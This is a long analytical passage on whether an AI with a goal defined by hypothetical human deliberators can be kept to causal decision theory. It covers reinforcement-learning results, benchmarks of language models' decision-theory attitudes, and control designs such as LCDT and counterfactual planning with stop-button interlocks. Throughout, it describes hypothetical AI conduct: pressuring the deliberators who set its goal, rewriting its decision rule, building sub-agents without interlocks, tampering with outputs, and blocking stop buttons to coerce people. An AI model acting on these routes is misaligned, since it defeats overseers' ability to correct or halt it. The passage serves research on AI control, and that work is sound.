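In Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, the deliberators score actions (U′) instead of worlds (U). If they conclude that an agent should cooperate with its copy, they give cooperating the higher score. An AI that maximises U′ will then cooperate without anyone having to persuade it, and without needing a view on decision theory.

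Christiano argues that this has little downside. Any successful AI needs some way to estimate what its acts would lead to, and a clever definition doesn't remove that engineering problem. He thinks U′ is no harder to define than U and perhaps easier, since possible worlds are vast and people might have to become very different to judge them, whereas actions are "close to home". The deliberators must understand the consequences of each action, but only as well as the AI does, because a benefit the AI can't anticipate wouldn't guide its choice anyway.

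So the process that the causal restriction protects could lift the restriction. Whether that would be a failure or a correction seems to depend on exactly what the deliberators return. Christiano does not discuss this question.

Suppose the deliberators return scores for particular acts. They might approve of taking one box and of cooperating with copies, and still give pushing a low score, because pushing is an attempt to make them settle for a goal they would otherwise reject. EDT's 86 points for pushing were on the AI's scale, under a goal that the pressure had helped to select. People judging the act by what they care about have no reason to use that figure. In this version, lifting the restriction to CDT looks like a correction that the deliberators endorse. The designers imposed CDT as a precaution, without having shown that it is true, and it would be odd to trust the deliberators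 with the whole future but not with this correction.

Suppose the deliberators return a general rule, such as "use EDT", together with a separate standard for judging worlds. The AI can only guess at both. If it assigns probability q to the rule being EDT, and scores its acts by whichever rule it expects, it makes the same calculation as the hedging agent and pushes when q is above 6.9 per cent. The only difference is that q is now its confidence that the deliberators would favour EDT, rather than its confidence in EDT itself. It would have dropped the restriction while the standard was still uncertain, which is when the restriction is needed, because an AI that already knew both parts of the result would have nothing left to influence.

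An endorsement is also less reliable if the AI influenced it. An AI that was already pressuring the deliberators might pressure them to approve of the pressure, and their approval would then be little evidence of whether it was right.

Christiano's own doubt is that advanced AI systems probably won't work by scoring every possible act and taking the best one, because they will also have to decide what to think about and how. Maximising expected utility over worlds may be a useful principle for organising such a system, and it isn't clear that maximising U′ could replace it. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he still thinks people may be able to delegate the subject to an AI. If he is right to worry, the parts of a real system would already have some way of evaluating counterfactuals built in before any verdict from the deliberators could influence them.

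### What reinforcement learning converges to

In the cases discussed so far, the AI starts with a decision theory that its designers chose. Developers of current systems train a neural network instead of writing a decision rule. They adjust the network until its behaviour scores well, and it acquires whatever way of making decisions the scoring favours.

James Bell and colleagues studied a simple form of this process in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Their learners estimate the reward that follows each act and shift towards the acts with the highest estimates. The environment can respond both to a learner's act and to its policy, which is the probability that the learner takes each act.

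Newcomb's problem shows what happens. Let θ be the probability that the learner takes one box. The predictor knows θ but not how the learner's random choice will come out on a given round, and it fills the opaque box with probability θ. Over many rounds, the average rewards are

one box: 1,000,000θ

both boxes: 1,000,000θ + 1,000

Taking both boxes earns 1,000 dollars more than taking one at every θ, so the learner does it more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, but taking both still earns 1,000 more. The learner ends up taking both almost every time and earns about a thousand dollars a round, when a policy of always taking one box would have earned a million.

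Bell and colleagues prove more generally that a learner that estimates values can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that takes only acts that are best given that the learner has that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent that the predictor knows to be a one-boxer would gain a thousand dollars by taking both. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some environments the learner normally can't converge to one, so it never settles on any policy.

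The learner comes to resemble a CDT agent here because its random variation works like an intervention. The predictor cannot foresee the individual draw, so the draw carries no information about what is in the box. If the predictor could foresee each draw with 99 per cent accuracy, taking one box would pay far more on average, and the same learning method would produce a one-boxer.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that CDT and EDT need different data. To estimate the quantities CDT uses, someone outside the system has to assign acts at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen. EDT needs only a record of what similar agents did and what they received. An AI that learned mainly from such records would therefore have better data for evidential estimates than for causal ones.

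No form of training can include the hypothetical deliberation, because its result never arrives as a reward. A trained AI's treatment of its correlation with the deliberators therefore has to carry over from other problems, and two AIs that behaved identically throughout training might treat that correlation differently.

In 2026 a small experiment used a similar mechanism to move Kimi K2.6, a language model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, towards CDT. The experimenters trained the model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 and the defector gained 2. The model produced 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The experimenters graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the average of the 16.

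Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages

(11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47.

Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages

(12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6.

Defection scores above the group's average of 0.75, so training reinforces it, even though a group of cooperators would average 1 and a group of defectors 0. As in Newcomb's problem, the method compares acts while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed.

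Training converged after 70 steps. The model was then 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. It also answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none, when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin. The experimenters chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and have no good estimate of how large it would be in commercial training. Still, rewards for particular moves in a game changed the model's answers to abstract philosophical questions. A developer who wanted a causal reasoner might use this effect, but later training for another purpose could presumably reverse it.

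### Attitudes that language models express

*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, introduced the first large test of how language models reason about these problems. The benchmark, now called DTBench, contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability, such as whether a model can work out what a given theory recommends in a given case, and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on them. Oesterheld and colleagues believe a perfect reasoner would score close to 100 per cent, because a second expert checked every answer. The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box.

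Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores tended to favour EDT over CDT. They considered whether all models might share the same bias and the more capable ones apply it more accurately. To test this, they compared each model's attitude in a scenario with its score on capability questions about that scenario. Overall capability still predicted attitudes after they controlled for these scores.

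Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that Anthropic found the same pattern when evaluating a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. In an informal analysis of models from many developers, the correlation between capability and preference against CDT was 0.8 overall, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause. Better reasoning may lead models to accept the arguments against CDT, or newer models may have been trained on more text by people who already reject it.

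A high score mainly shows that a model disagrees with CDT, not that it favours EDT in particular, because EDT and the logical decision theories give the same answer to nearly all the attitude questions. When the experimenters who trained Kimi asked other models directly, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 samples. The difference between EDT and functional decision theory hardly matters for the causal restriction, because an agent following either one can have a reason to tamper.

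Expressed attitudes can also change with the prompt. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the ordinary wording of Newcomb's problem, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Some questions measure more than one thing. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program it is helping to write will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could give it simply because it sees no duty to raise the matter.

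### Choices in the prisoner's dilemma

A model's opinion about decision theory may not govern what it does, so evidence about choices matters separately. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions at each of eleven levels. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models diverged:

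| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises gradually from none to full |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from none to full |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full |

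The six models in the last three rows all reached full cooperation at between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. A selfish CDT agent would defect at every level, since a similarity score gives it no influence over the other player.

To learn why the models cooperated, Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the player's own payoff was prominent throughout, and concern for joint welfare was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the models relied more on superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners facing the same problem will reach the same answer. This idea appeared in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. The cooperation therefore looks much more like evidential reasoning than kindness. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not control, and therefore to defect.

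Kundu and colleagues also propose a model of how such players reason. An agent considering a departure from a shared strategy supposes that the other player will make the same change with probability b, and will otherwise stay put. With the payoffs used earlier for the copied prisoner, leaving mutual defection is worthwhile when

2b > 1,

and leaving mutual cooperation is worthwhile when

b + 3(1 − b) > 2.

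The first holds when b is above one half and the second when b is below one half, so only cooperation is stable when b is above one half. CDT corresponds to setting b to zero, no matter how similar the players are.

A further test varied the stated basis of the similarity score. The models responded in much the same way whether it was moral dilemmas, personality tests or scientific knowledge. In two control conditions, the score supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25 and 67 per cent of games respectively when the score was 100.

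Models also overestimated their similarity to each other when they scored it themselves. Their answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, differed so much that they defected almost every time when the scores were based on actual agreement, with an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead judged another's similarity from its answers and explanations, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

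In a dilemma, this mistake may help both players. It would be more worrying in an AI with a hypothetical goal, because even a weak correlation is enough for EDT to recommend pushing in the serve/push example. An AI that too readily assumes others reason as it does could imagine such a correlation with deliberators whose conclusions are unrelated to its own. It would then push, giving up 5 points without getting an easier goal, and anyone relying on the hard goal would get less of it.

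GPT 5.4 mini is the only one of the nine models whose choices fit the causal restriction at every level, but its record is hard to interpret. Defection is the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a model could give that answer every time without comparing causal counterfactuals. A more informative test would be a dilemma in which the other player sees the model's move and copies it. Cooperating would then cause the other player to cooperate, so a CDT agent would cooperate, while a model that had only learned the textbook answer would still defect.

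## Designs meant to keep the restriction in place

A developer who builds a causal reasoner still has to stop it from installing a successor theory. The precommitment argument applies only to an AI that can change its decision rule, expects others to study it afterwards, and gains more from the change than it loses. A design could block the argument by removing any one of these conditions. Researchers proposed several of the designs below for other purposes, such as preventing deception or keeping a stop button working, so this section is inferring how they would apply to a hypothetical deliberation.

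### An agent that ignores its influence on other agents

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi, Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a variant of CDT called Lonely CDT (LCDT). They wanted to rule out deception but could not define it exactly, so they looked for something broader to rule out. An agent that ignores its effect on others' decisions has little reason to deceive them.

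An LCDT agent starts with an ordinary causal model in which certain nodes carry a label saying that they are decisions, whether by people or by machines. Before comparing its options, the agent follows every path from its present decision to another decision and cuts the last link. Its own later decisions count as other decisions. To fill the gap, it uses a fixed prior π over what it is about to do. If B is someone else's decision, the agent replaces P(b | a) with

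$$P_L(b)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,P(b\mid a)$$

which is the same for every act it considers. The agent may know perfectly well that its acts affect B. It makes the cuts only when it chooses.

Shimi and colleagues tried LCDT on a simple imitation problem. A human takes one action with probability ¼ and another with probability ¾, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it picks the same action as the human. The expected reward is 0.75 for the likelier action and 0.25 for the other. Nothing the agent does affects the human, so LCDT has no causal links to cut and picks the likelier action, as CDT does.

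They then added an earlier step at which the agent can choose the algorithm that will make the later choice. A CDT agent leaves itself alone because its existing algorithm will already get 0.75, the best available. An LCDT agent leaves itself alone for a different reason, which is that it has cut the link between this step and its later choice. Suppose its prior implies that its later self will pick the likelier action with probability 0.9. Every option at the earlier step is then worth

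0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7,

including doing nothing. Shimi and colleagues expect an agent in this position to do whatever is cheapest, which is nothing.

CDT and LCDT agents behave differently in a harder test, where the agent has to match the answers of HCH, an idealised human who can consult simulated humans, who can in turn consult further simulated humans. The agent carries a model of HCH, and self-modification can now alter this model as well as the agent's algorithm. A CDT agent rewrites the model so that it always gives the same answer, which is easy to match. An LCDT agent has no incentive to do this, because it reasons as if its decisions cannot affect other decision-makers, including the simulated humans. The test resembles causal tampering with a deliberation, since the CDT agent changes the process that sets its target.

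LCDT would therefore close two gaps in the plain causal restriction. Deliberators who read a successor's code are decision-makers, so an LCDT agent would not count the 67 points that a CDT agent expects from installing a pusher. An AI that suspects it is the copy the deliberators are watching would also stop counting its effect on them. But LCDT has to cut off influence at the first decision on each path. Shimi and colleagues considered a weaker version that lets influence pass through one decision before cutting it off, and an agent using that version modified itself in every test that allowed self-modification except the simple imitation problem.

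### Seeing no gain is weaker than refusing

An LCDT agent has no reason either to change its decision rule or to protect it. A commenter on the LCDT post pointed out that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its future self will act the same way regardless of what it does now. Hubinger accepted this because he wanted an agent that never deceives, and an agent that is going to delete itself will do so during training, where its developers can see and correct the problem.

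That answer is less reassuring when the aim is to keep a decision theory in place. An LCDT agent could adopt a new rule just because it ran slightly faster and saved a little electricity, without considering how the rule would treat the deliberators. The developers might catch this in training, but only if a similar opportunity came up there.

Hubinger also argued that LCDT should prevent an agent from ever believing that self-modification will have any effect. This holds as long as the agent's code affects outcomes only through decisions. But suppose an automatic scanner reads the code in Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box with 99 per cent accuracy. The scanner is not an agent, so LCDT leaves the causal path from the code to the box intact. Installing one-boxing code raises the expected contents of the box from 10,000 dollars to 990,000, so an LCDT agent will install it while believing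 that its later choice will stay the same.

Deliberations that someone physically runs have a similar loophole. Another objection in the comments was that an agent that cannot influence which of two buttons a person presses can still swap the wires behind them. An LCDT agent could likewise leave the deliberators' reasoning alone and alter the printout. Shimi replied that the agent would at least have no reason to hide the wiring, since it thinks nothing it does affects the observer. That would help if someone inspected the printer in time.

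### Plans, kites and false beliefs

CDT agents carry out long plans by influencing their own later decisions, and LCDT ignores that influence. Shimi and colleagues describe how an LCDT agent might still take the first step towards a paperclip factory if its prior makes it likely that its later self will carry on. Suppose laying the foundations has a utility of −1, a finished factory has a utility of 10, and the prior assigns probability c to the later self doing the building. Laying the foundations then has an expected utility of 10c − 1, so the agent starts only if c is above 0.1. A CDT agent would expect a utility of 9, because it knows that its later self will finish the job once the foundations exist.

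The result depends on the prior, and one commenter thought either choice of prior was bad. An agent that expects to take no further actions will never begin a multi-step plan. It may not even gather information, since thinking a problem through also takes several steps. An agent that expects to go on much as it does now regains long-term planning, along with some of the dangers that LCDT is meant to remove. Shimi said he did not know how to decide where the prior should come from.

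A more basic worry is that an agent that believes it can't influence other agents may have to believe that it influences nothing. The commenter who raised it imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite. The owner can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. Burning the kite would rule out the first two options, but under LCDT the agent assumes that its act makes no difference to what the owner does. It could end up 99 per cent sure that the kite no longer exists and 80 per cent sure that the owner is still flying it. Nearly everything an agent does changes somebody's options slightly, so it would form conflicting beliefs like these all the time.

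Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction because it appears only when the agent makes a decision, not in its learning. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that a causal model with cut links will still produce a score for every act. He pictured the owner miming with a rope that has no kite on the end. The scores may be meaningless. The commenter suggested removing the contradiction by having the agent treat other people's future options as part of their decisions, but the resulting agent thinks most of its acts do almost nothing.

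Shimi and Hubinger's main defence was that LCDT agents don't need to act on people. An LCDT agent sees no point in asking someone to open a door, but it could be useful for simulating something wiser than itself, such as HCH. The commenter doubted that anything could simulate HCH accurately without containing agents, which the LCDT agent would be unable to adjust sensibly. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. The defence is also of limited use here. LCDT might be enough for an AI that only has to report what the deliberators would conclude, but an AI that has to bring about the world they would want must work with people.

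A capable reasoner may also reject a model it knows is wrong, much as it would reject a built-in belief that 2 + 2 = 5. The reasoning an agent uses to build a causal model should also let it recognize that a link exists where LCDT has cut one. Shimi answered that the agent chooses using only the truncated model, which lacks the facts that would reveal the cut. Hubinger added that the agent would have to use LCDT to decide to abandon LCDT, so abandoning it would look pointless.

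One can also read LCDT as a preference instead of a belief. The agent wants to achieve its goal, but not by way of other agents, just as a person may want to do good but not by killing anyone. On this reading, the agent has no false belief to correct. On either reading, the design depends on which parts of the agent's model are labeled as agents. Shimi and colleagues concede that their guarantees disappear if the agent models a human as a mechanism in which no single component counts as an agent. It could then look for inputs that make this mechanism behave conveniently. It could also model its own future self as a processor and look for logic gates to change.

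### Planning in a deliberately altered world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the false model an explicit part of the design. He describes each agent with two diagrams, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. The learning world is the agent's real situation, where it observes and acts. The planning world is a model the agent builds from those observations, with some deliberate changes. The agent works out which act would do best in the planning world, then performs that act in the real one.

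His simplest example with a stop button has three interlocks. The agent halts if someone presses the button, if it has run longer than a set time, or if its expected score in the planning world rises above a limit, which may mean that its power has suddenly grown. None of these interlocks exists in the planning world. Pressing the button there doesn't affect what the agent can do next, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.

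Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the interlocks block its goal and remove them. He thinks this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the goal. The real agent works out what the planning-world agent would do and copies it, and could be called perfectly rational under a scoring rule that gives it a point each time it does so. This answers the charge of false belief better than the truncated model alone, because the real agent can know everything about its interlocks without that knowledge entering the plan. The agent might still damage an interlock for some unrelated reason, because it has learned something false, or during a random exploratory act, and Holtman says that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero.

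The same method could target the incentive to replace CDT. Designers might give the AI a planning world in which every predictor and every deliberator studies its original code, regardless of what code it installs later. In Newcomb's problem, the chance that the box is full is then the same for every successor, so becoming a one-boxer loses a thousand dollars. When deliberators will in fact read the successor's code, the AI still calculates that a server does better than a pusher by 5 points. The AI would therefore have a reason to keep its rule, whereas an LCDT agent is indifferent. But it would also miss real opportunities to gain by committing itself.

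For Holtman, the main difficulty with self-improvement is what he calls the sub-agent problem. Much of his paper is about protecting the agent's processor, for example with alarmed zones that the agent is penalized for entering. But an agent that cannot touch its own processor may still build a second agent. It would do this to score well in the planning world, where interlocks have no use, so the second agent is unlikely to have any. The power limit may halt the first agent before it finishes building the second. If the second is already running, the interlock stops only the first. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping sub-agents as unsolved.

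Similarly, the AI would probably not pass an altered planning world on to the systems it builds. It might build an assistant with an accurate model of the world, because nothing in its own plan makes an accurate model look harmful. If the assistant uses CDT, it will see that predictors read current code, and the precommitment argument will apply to it in full.

### What LCDT and counterfactual planning share

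In his comments on the LCDT post, Holtman described an LCDT agent as a counterfactual planner. Its planning world is an accurate causal model of how the agent interacts with its surroundings, but with the links cut. The agent finds the best act in this planning world and performs it in the world that the uncut model describes. The cuts remove what the influence-diagram papers call an instrumental control incentive, in this case over other agents' decisions.

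The designs differ in where they edit the model. Holtman's main examples change the software the agent's processor runs in the planning world and leave everything outside the processor alone, while LCDT changes how other people respond. Holtman thinks his version gives a more coherent world, since a processor running different software is easier to imagine than a man flying a kite that has burned. He also noted that the LCDT post leaves open how the agent obtains B, how anyone identifies the decisions in it, and whether the prior may take earlier events into account. He limited his safety analysis to the manipulation of other agents because he could not easily see how the self-modification test would extend to an agent that makes many decisions over time, which is the case that matters most for the causal restriction.

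Holtman does not think that either method removes every incentive to deceive. People in the planning world still react to things, and the agent may gain by exploiting how they react. He gave the example of a footballer choosing a side on which to shoot. Suppose the agent scores with probability 0.5 if it and the goalkeeper both go left, 0.3 if both go right, and 0.9 if they go different ways. If the keeper has learned to go left 80 per cent of the time, the agent can expect

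left: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

right: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

and it shoots right, against the keeper's expectation. (The figures are invented.) Cutting the link from the shot to the keeper's decision doesn't help, because the agent is using an expectation that the keeper already has. Holtman proposed replacing that expectation with a random one. Against a keeper who goes either way with equal chance, shooting left scores 0.7 and shooting right 0.6, so the agent plays to its strength and the real keeper can rely on it.

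Shimi doubted that this was deception, since the shot reveals what the agent wants. He also pointed out that a single game has no link to cut, and Holtman agreed that the example needs repeated games in which the keeper remembers earlier shots. Holtman's paper gives a more harmful example, in which an agent that wants paperclips might threaten people to make them help. The threat would work better if the agent first blocked access to the stop button, so the agent would have an indirect reason to control the button even though it has no effect in the agent's planning world.

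### Limits on the agent itself

Designers could also leave the decision theory unchanged and restrict what the AI thinks about and does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the developers of functional decision theory, conceded in a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen that a CDT agent might serve as a first powerful AI under three conditions. It should think only about a bounded range of things near it in space, time and probability, and it should not be superintelligent in every domain. It also should not be free to modify itself, because it might then lose the other two properties.

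Each condition weakens the precommitment argument. A ban on self-modification stops the AI from changing its rule, if the ban also covers building other agents. A narrower intelligence is more likely to make a mistake when rewriting itself. Limiting what the AI thinks about leaves it fewer predictors to consider. In the earlier example, an AI worth 100 units expected a new rule to gain it 0.6 units in each of twenty dealings, so it would accept up to a 10.7 per cent risk of ruining itself. If it can consider only three of those dealings, the total gain falls from 12 units to 1.8, and the acceptable risk falls to about 1.8 per cent.

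Holtman gives a simple way to impose a time limit. His short-horizon agent acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, so it never acts for the sake of a later benefit. If changing its decision theory would bring benefits only after N steps, the agent would see only the drawbacks. Shimi and colleagues object that nobody knows how to choose N, since the AI is useless if N is too small and can deceive again if N is too large.

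Yudkowsky's concession does not cover the proposal that the causal restriction is supposed to protect. He had in mind a first AI with the limited task of preventing the next one from destroying the world. He called CDT unsuitable for ambitious goals such as coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He was mainly worried about losses in bargaining, but a goal defined by a hypothetical deliberation is just as ambitious. Such a goal also conflicts with limiting what the AI may think about. The AI has to estimate what people would conclude after reflecting for far longer than anyone has ever lived, so its designers would have to exempt the deliberation from the limit, even though that is where they least want the AI looking for ways to exert influence.

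He added that programmers should understand the decision theory one step more sophisticated than the one they program. Someone who knows why logical decision theories differ from CDT can better see which thoughts a CDT agent must not have.

### Choosing the cut-off in advance

If a CDT agent is going to install a successor theory anyway, its designers could build it to follow that theory's rule from the start, with the cut-off time fixed at its creation. The AI would then have no reason to make the change itself. This is an inference from the successor theory, and nobody appears to have worked it out as a design.

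The main benefit is that designers would know when the cut-off falls. A CDT agent left to itself sets its cut-off when it first commits itself, which might be the first day or the tenth. With the cut-off at creation, everything recorded earlier is safe, including brain data and the original source code, and everything the AI can affect afterwards is exposed. This protects no more than before, so the AI would still install a pusher if it expected deliberators to receive a copy of its program on day 5.

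Moving the cut-off does not seem to help. If it came a year after creation, the AI would spend that year as an ordinary CDT agent with good reasons to commit itself early. If it came a year before creation, the AI would choose its policy as though the policy could still affect what its designers thought and what the brain scans recorded.

Creation is also hard to date. Developers train a network for months, adjust it, copy it and run many instances, and any of these events could count as the start. An AI that counts the start of training as its creation may think it can influence anything its developers record during training. The rule also requires the AI to judge policies by the beliefs it had at the cut-off, when it had learned least. An error in those beliefs could shape its conduct long after the AI discovered it, because the rule does not let the AI redo the calculation.

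### Valuing the restriction for its own sake

An AI that wants paperclips has no inherent reason to keep using CDT, but designers could give it one. Suppose the AI receives a bonus of k points if it, and everything it builds, still uses CDT at the end. It would then replace CDT only if doing so gained more than k points. In the earlier examples, the AI could gain 12 points from ordinary dealings and another 67 from deliberators who read its successor's code, so a bonus above 79 would outweigh both.

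The designers have to choose k before anyone knows what scale the deliberation's standard will use, and a bonus of 79 is negligible if the standard can award millions. They could avoid this problem by making the restriction outweigh any amount of the other goal, but the AI would then put causal reasoning ahead of everything the deliberators care about, and might resist any attempt to repair its decision theory. Holtman gives a similar warning about penalties for entering the zone around a processor. If the penalty is very high, the agent has a reason to spend its resources on defences, which could endanger bystanders.

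Someone would also have to define what the AI is supposed to value. A CDT agent that signs an enforceable contract is still using CDT, but it is less clear whether an agent is using CDT when it follows a table of instructions that a CDT agent compiled last week. A definition that allows the table also allows a pusher, while one that forbids every fixed instruction would prevent the AI from using an ordinary thermostat.

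### Deliberators who ignore the AI

These designs all act on the AI. A commenter in the forum thread about Christiano's proposal suggested protecting the deliberation instead. The deliberators should take no input from the AI, not run it, and give their result blind. The commenter called this the reverse of keeping an AI in a box, because the deliberators have to keep the AI out. On this view, running the AI inside the deliberation is no different from running any other dangerous AI there.

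In the three-variable graph, this deletes the arrow from the AI's algorithm, L, to the result, D. If L was the only connection between them, conditioning on an act no longer changes the probability of D:

$$P(D\mid A=a)=P(D)$$

The do-operator gave the same result for a causal reasoner, but this design also gives it for an evidential one. A logical agent, too, finds that no output of its algorithm makes a difference. The protection would therefore survive if the AI replaced CDT, if someone argued it out of CDT, or if training never produced a causal reasoner.

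Leaving the program switched off would not be enough, because the deliberators' conclusions may still depend on facts about the algorithm if they reason about how AIs of this kind behave. An evidential AI might also find a common cause that nobody can delete, such as the character of the people who built it and supplied the brain data. In the serve/push example, a correlation of only about 5.6 percentage points is enough for it to start pushing.

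Christiano replied that the isolation would be temporary. He said the deliberators would let the AI in once they were capable enough, because this is how they would control it. Another participant took him to mean that the deliberators might choose to reason about the AI once they had enough theory to do so safely.

An AI that uses evidential or logical decision theory can anticipate this. Let r be the probability that the deliberators eventually study it, and δ the amount by which a pusher's conduct would then raise the chance of the easy goal. The AI pushes when 90rδ is greater than 5. If δ is 0.8, r only has to exceed about 6.9 per cent. Because the deliberation has no deadline, people have a long time in which to become curious about the AI.

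To study the AI safely, the deliberators would have to make δ small. Even if they were certain to study it, the AI would serve as long as its conduct could not shift their choice by more than about 5.6 percentage points. They might achieve this by deciding what they want before they study the AI, then using what they learn only to express that decision in terms the AI will carry out correctly. But the AI has to act long before it could know whether they followed that order, so its conduct depends on how far it expects them to follow it.

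## What the restriction costs in capability

A CDT agent does worse than some other agents when the people it deals with can predict it. Some of these losses disappear if the agent can bind itself before anyone makes the prediction. Others remain however often it rewrites itself, because they depend on code or correlations that the rewriting cannot affect. An agent that follows the successor theory ignores deliberators who hold only its original code, but it is also helpless against adversaries who hold only that code.

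### Blackmail with current code and with original code

In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail problem, a researcher obtains the source code of a rich AI that trades on the stock market. The researcher can predict AI systems perfectly from their source code, and has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

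Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays the 100 million because refusing would lose it 150 million. The researcher releases the virus because they can see from the agent's code that it will pay. They would not have made the demand of an agent that was sure to refuse.

A CDT agent can escape the blackmail if it acts before the researcher reads its code. By rewriting itself to refuse, it changes what the researcher will read and saves $100 million, so it should pay any smaller amount for the chance to do so. Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher always blackmails an agent that would pay, and mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability ε. A refuser then loses $150ε million on average, compared with $100 million for a payer, so refusing is better whenever ε is below two thirds.

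In Retro Blackmail the researcher has the agent's original code, and the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein add that it might even pay to avoid being cured. Suppose someone offers a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that the separate instance the researcher is studying turns the patch down. If it does, the researcher releases the virus, and a patched agent loses 150 million where an unpatched one loses 100 million. If the instance accepts the patch, there is no virus and the patch makes no difference. By the agent's own reckoning, the patch therefore costs

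150q − 100q = 50q million dollars.

q could be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and the agent would then give up $49 million to avoid the patch. Including the ransom, it would lose $149 million in total, while a logical agent would lose nothing.

More warning would not help. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would decline the patch even before the researcher obtained the original code, because that code was already settled when the agent began to reason.

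Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, suggests a remedy that keeps CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he observes that blackmail also fails against a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. With the figures above, a dislike of paying worth more than $50 million would be enough. If designers built in this dislike from the start, the original code would contain it too, so it should also prevent Retro Blackmail (an inference, since Schwarz discusses only ordinary blackmail). But an AI with a hypothetical goal is supposed to want only what the deliberation lays down, and nobody knows the scale of that goal in advance. The AI would also let the disaster happen if a blackmailer misjudged it, which is hard to defend if the threat is to people rather than money.

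### A ten-dollar ultimatum

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer is a CDT agent and the responder has committed, perhaps by publishing its source code, to reject any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent treats the commitment as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent rather than getting nothing.

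A CDT agent might try to avoid being left with a cent by building a successor that never offers more than five dollars. Yudkowsky argued in his 2018 exchange with Cohen that this would fail against an opponent that uses a logical decision theory and has already simulated the agent. If the opponent would give way to a tough successor, the agent would build one, and the opponent would get $5. If the opponent would hold out against any successor, the agent would build a compliant one, because a compliant successor would earn a cent and a tough one nothing. The opponent therefore does better by holding out. The CDT agent sees no connection between its choice of successor and the opponent's firmness, because the opponent has already reached its policy by simulating the agent. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents and everything they build lose all such contests of commitment.

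Cohen doubted that an opponent could say which agents count as a CDT agent's offspring, because an AI's actions can bring other agents into existence anywhere and in any number of ways. If offspring means every agent that appears after the first CDT agent, the opponent has to bully all of them. If it means agents with similar goals, every AI with humanlike goals already counts as the offspring of human causal decision theorists. If it means agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, directly or through a chain of others, an AI counts if even one of its developers or their ancestors was a CDT agent. Under any of these definitions, giving the AI a different decision theory would not protect it from being bullied.

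Yudkowsky answered that the successor is a particular algorithm that CDT agents tend to arrive at, and that it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen thought the successor could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the agent expected to meet. Another participant pointed out that the opponent needs to know the successor's history, which the successor has a strong incentive to hide.

Cohen also called the problem unfair by his critics' own standard. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares set aside problems that reward or punish agents directly for their decision procedure. An opponent seems to do something similar if it treats two agents differently because of their ancestry when both would behave identically. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the opponent to consider ancestry. The opponent only has to predict whether whoever chose the proposer would have given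 in to a firm responder, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider predictions about behaviour fair.

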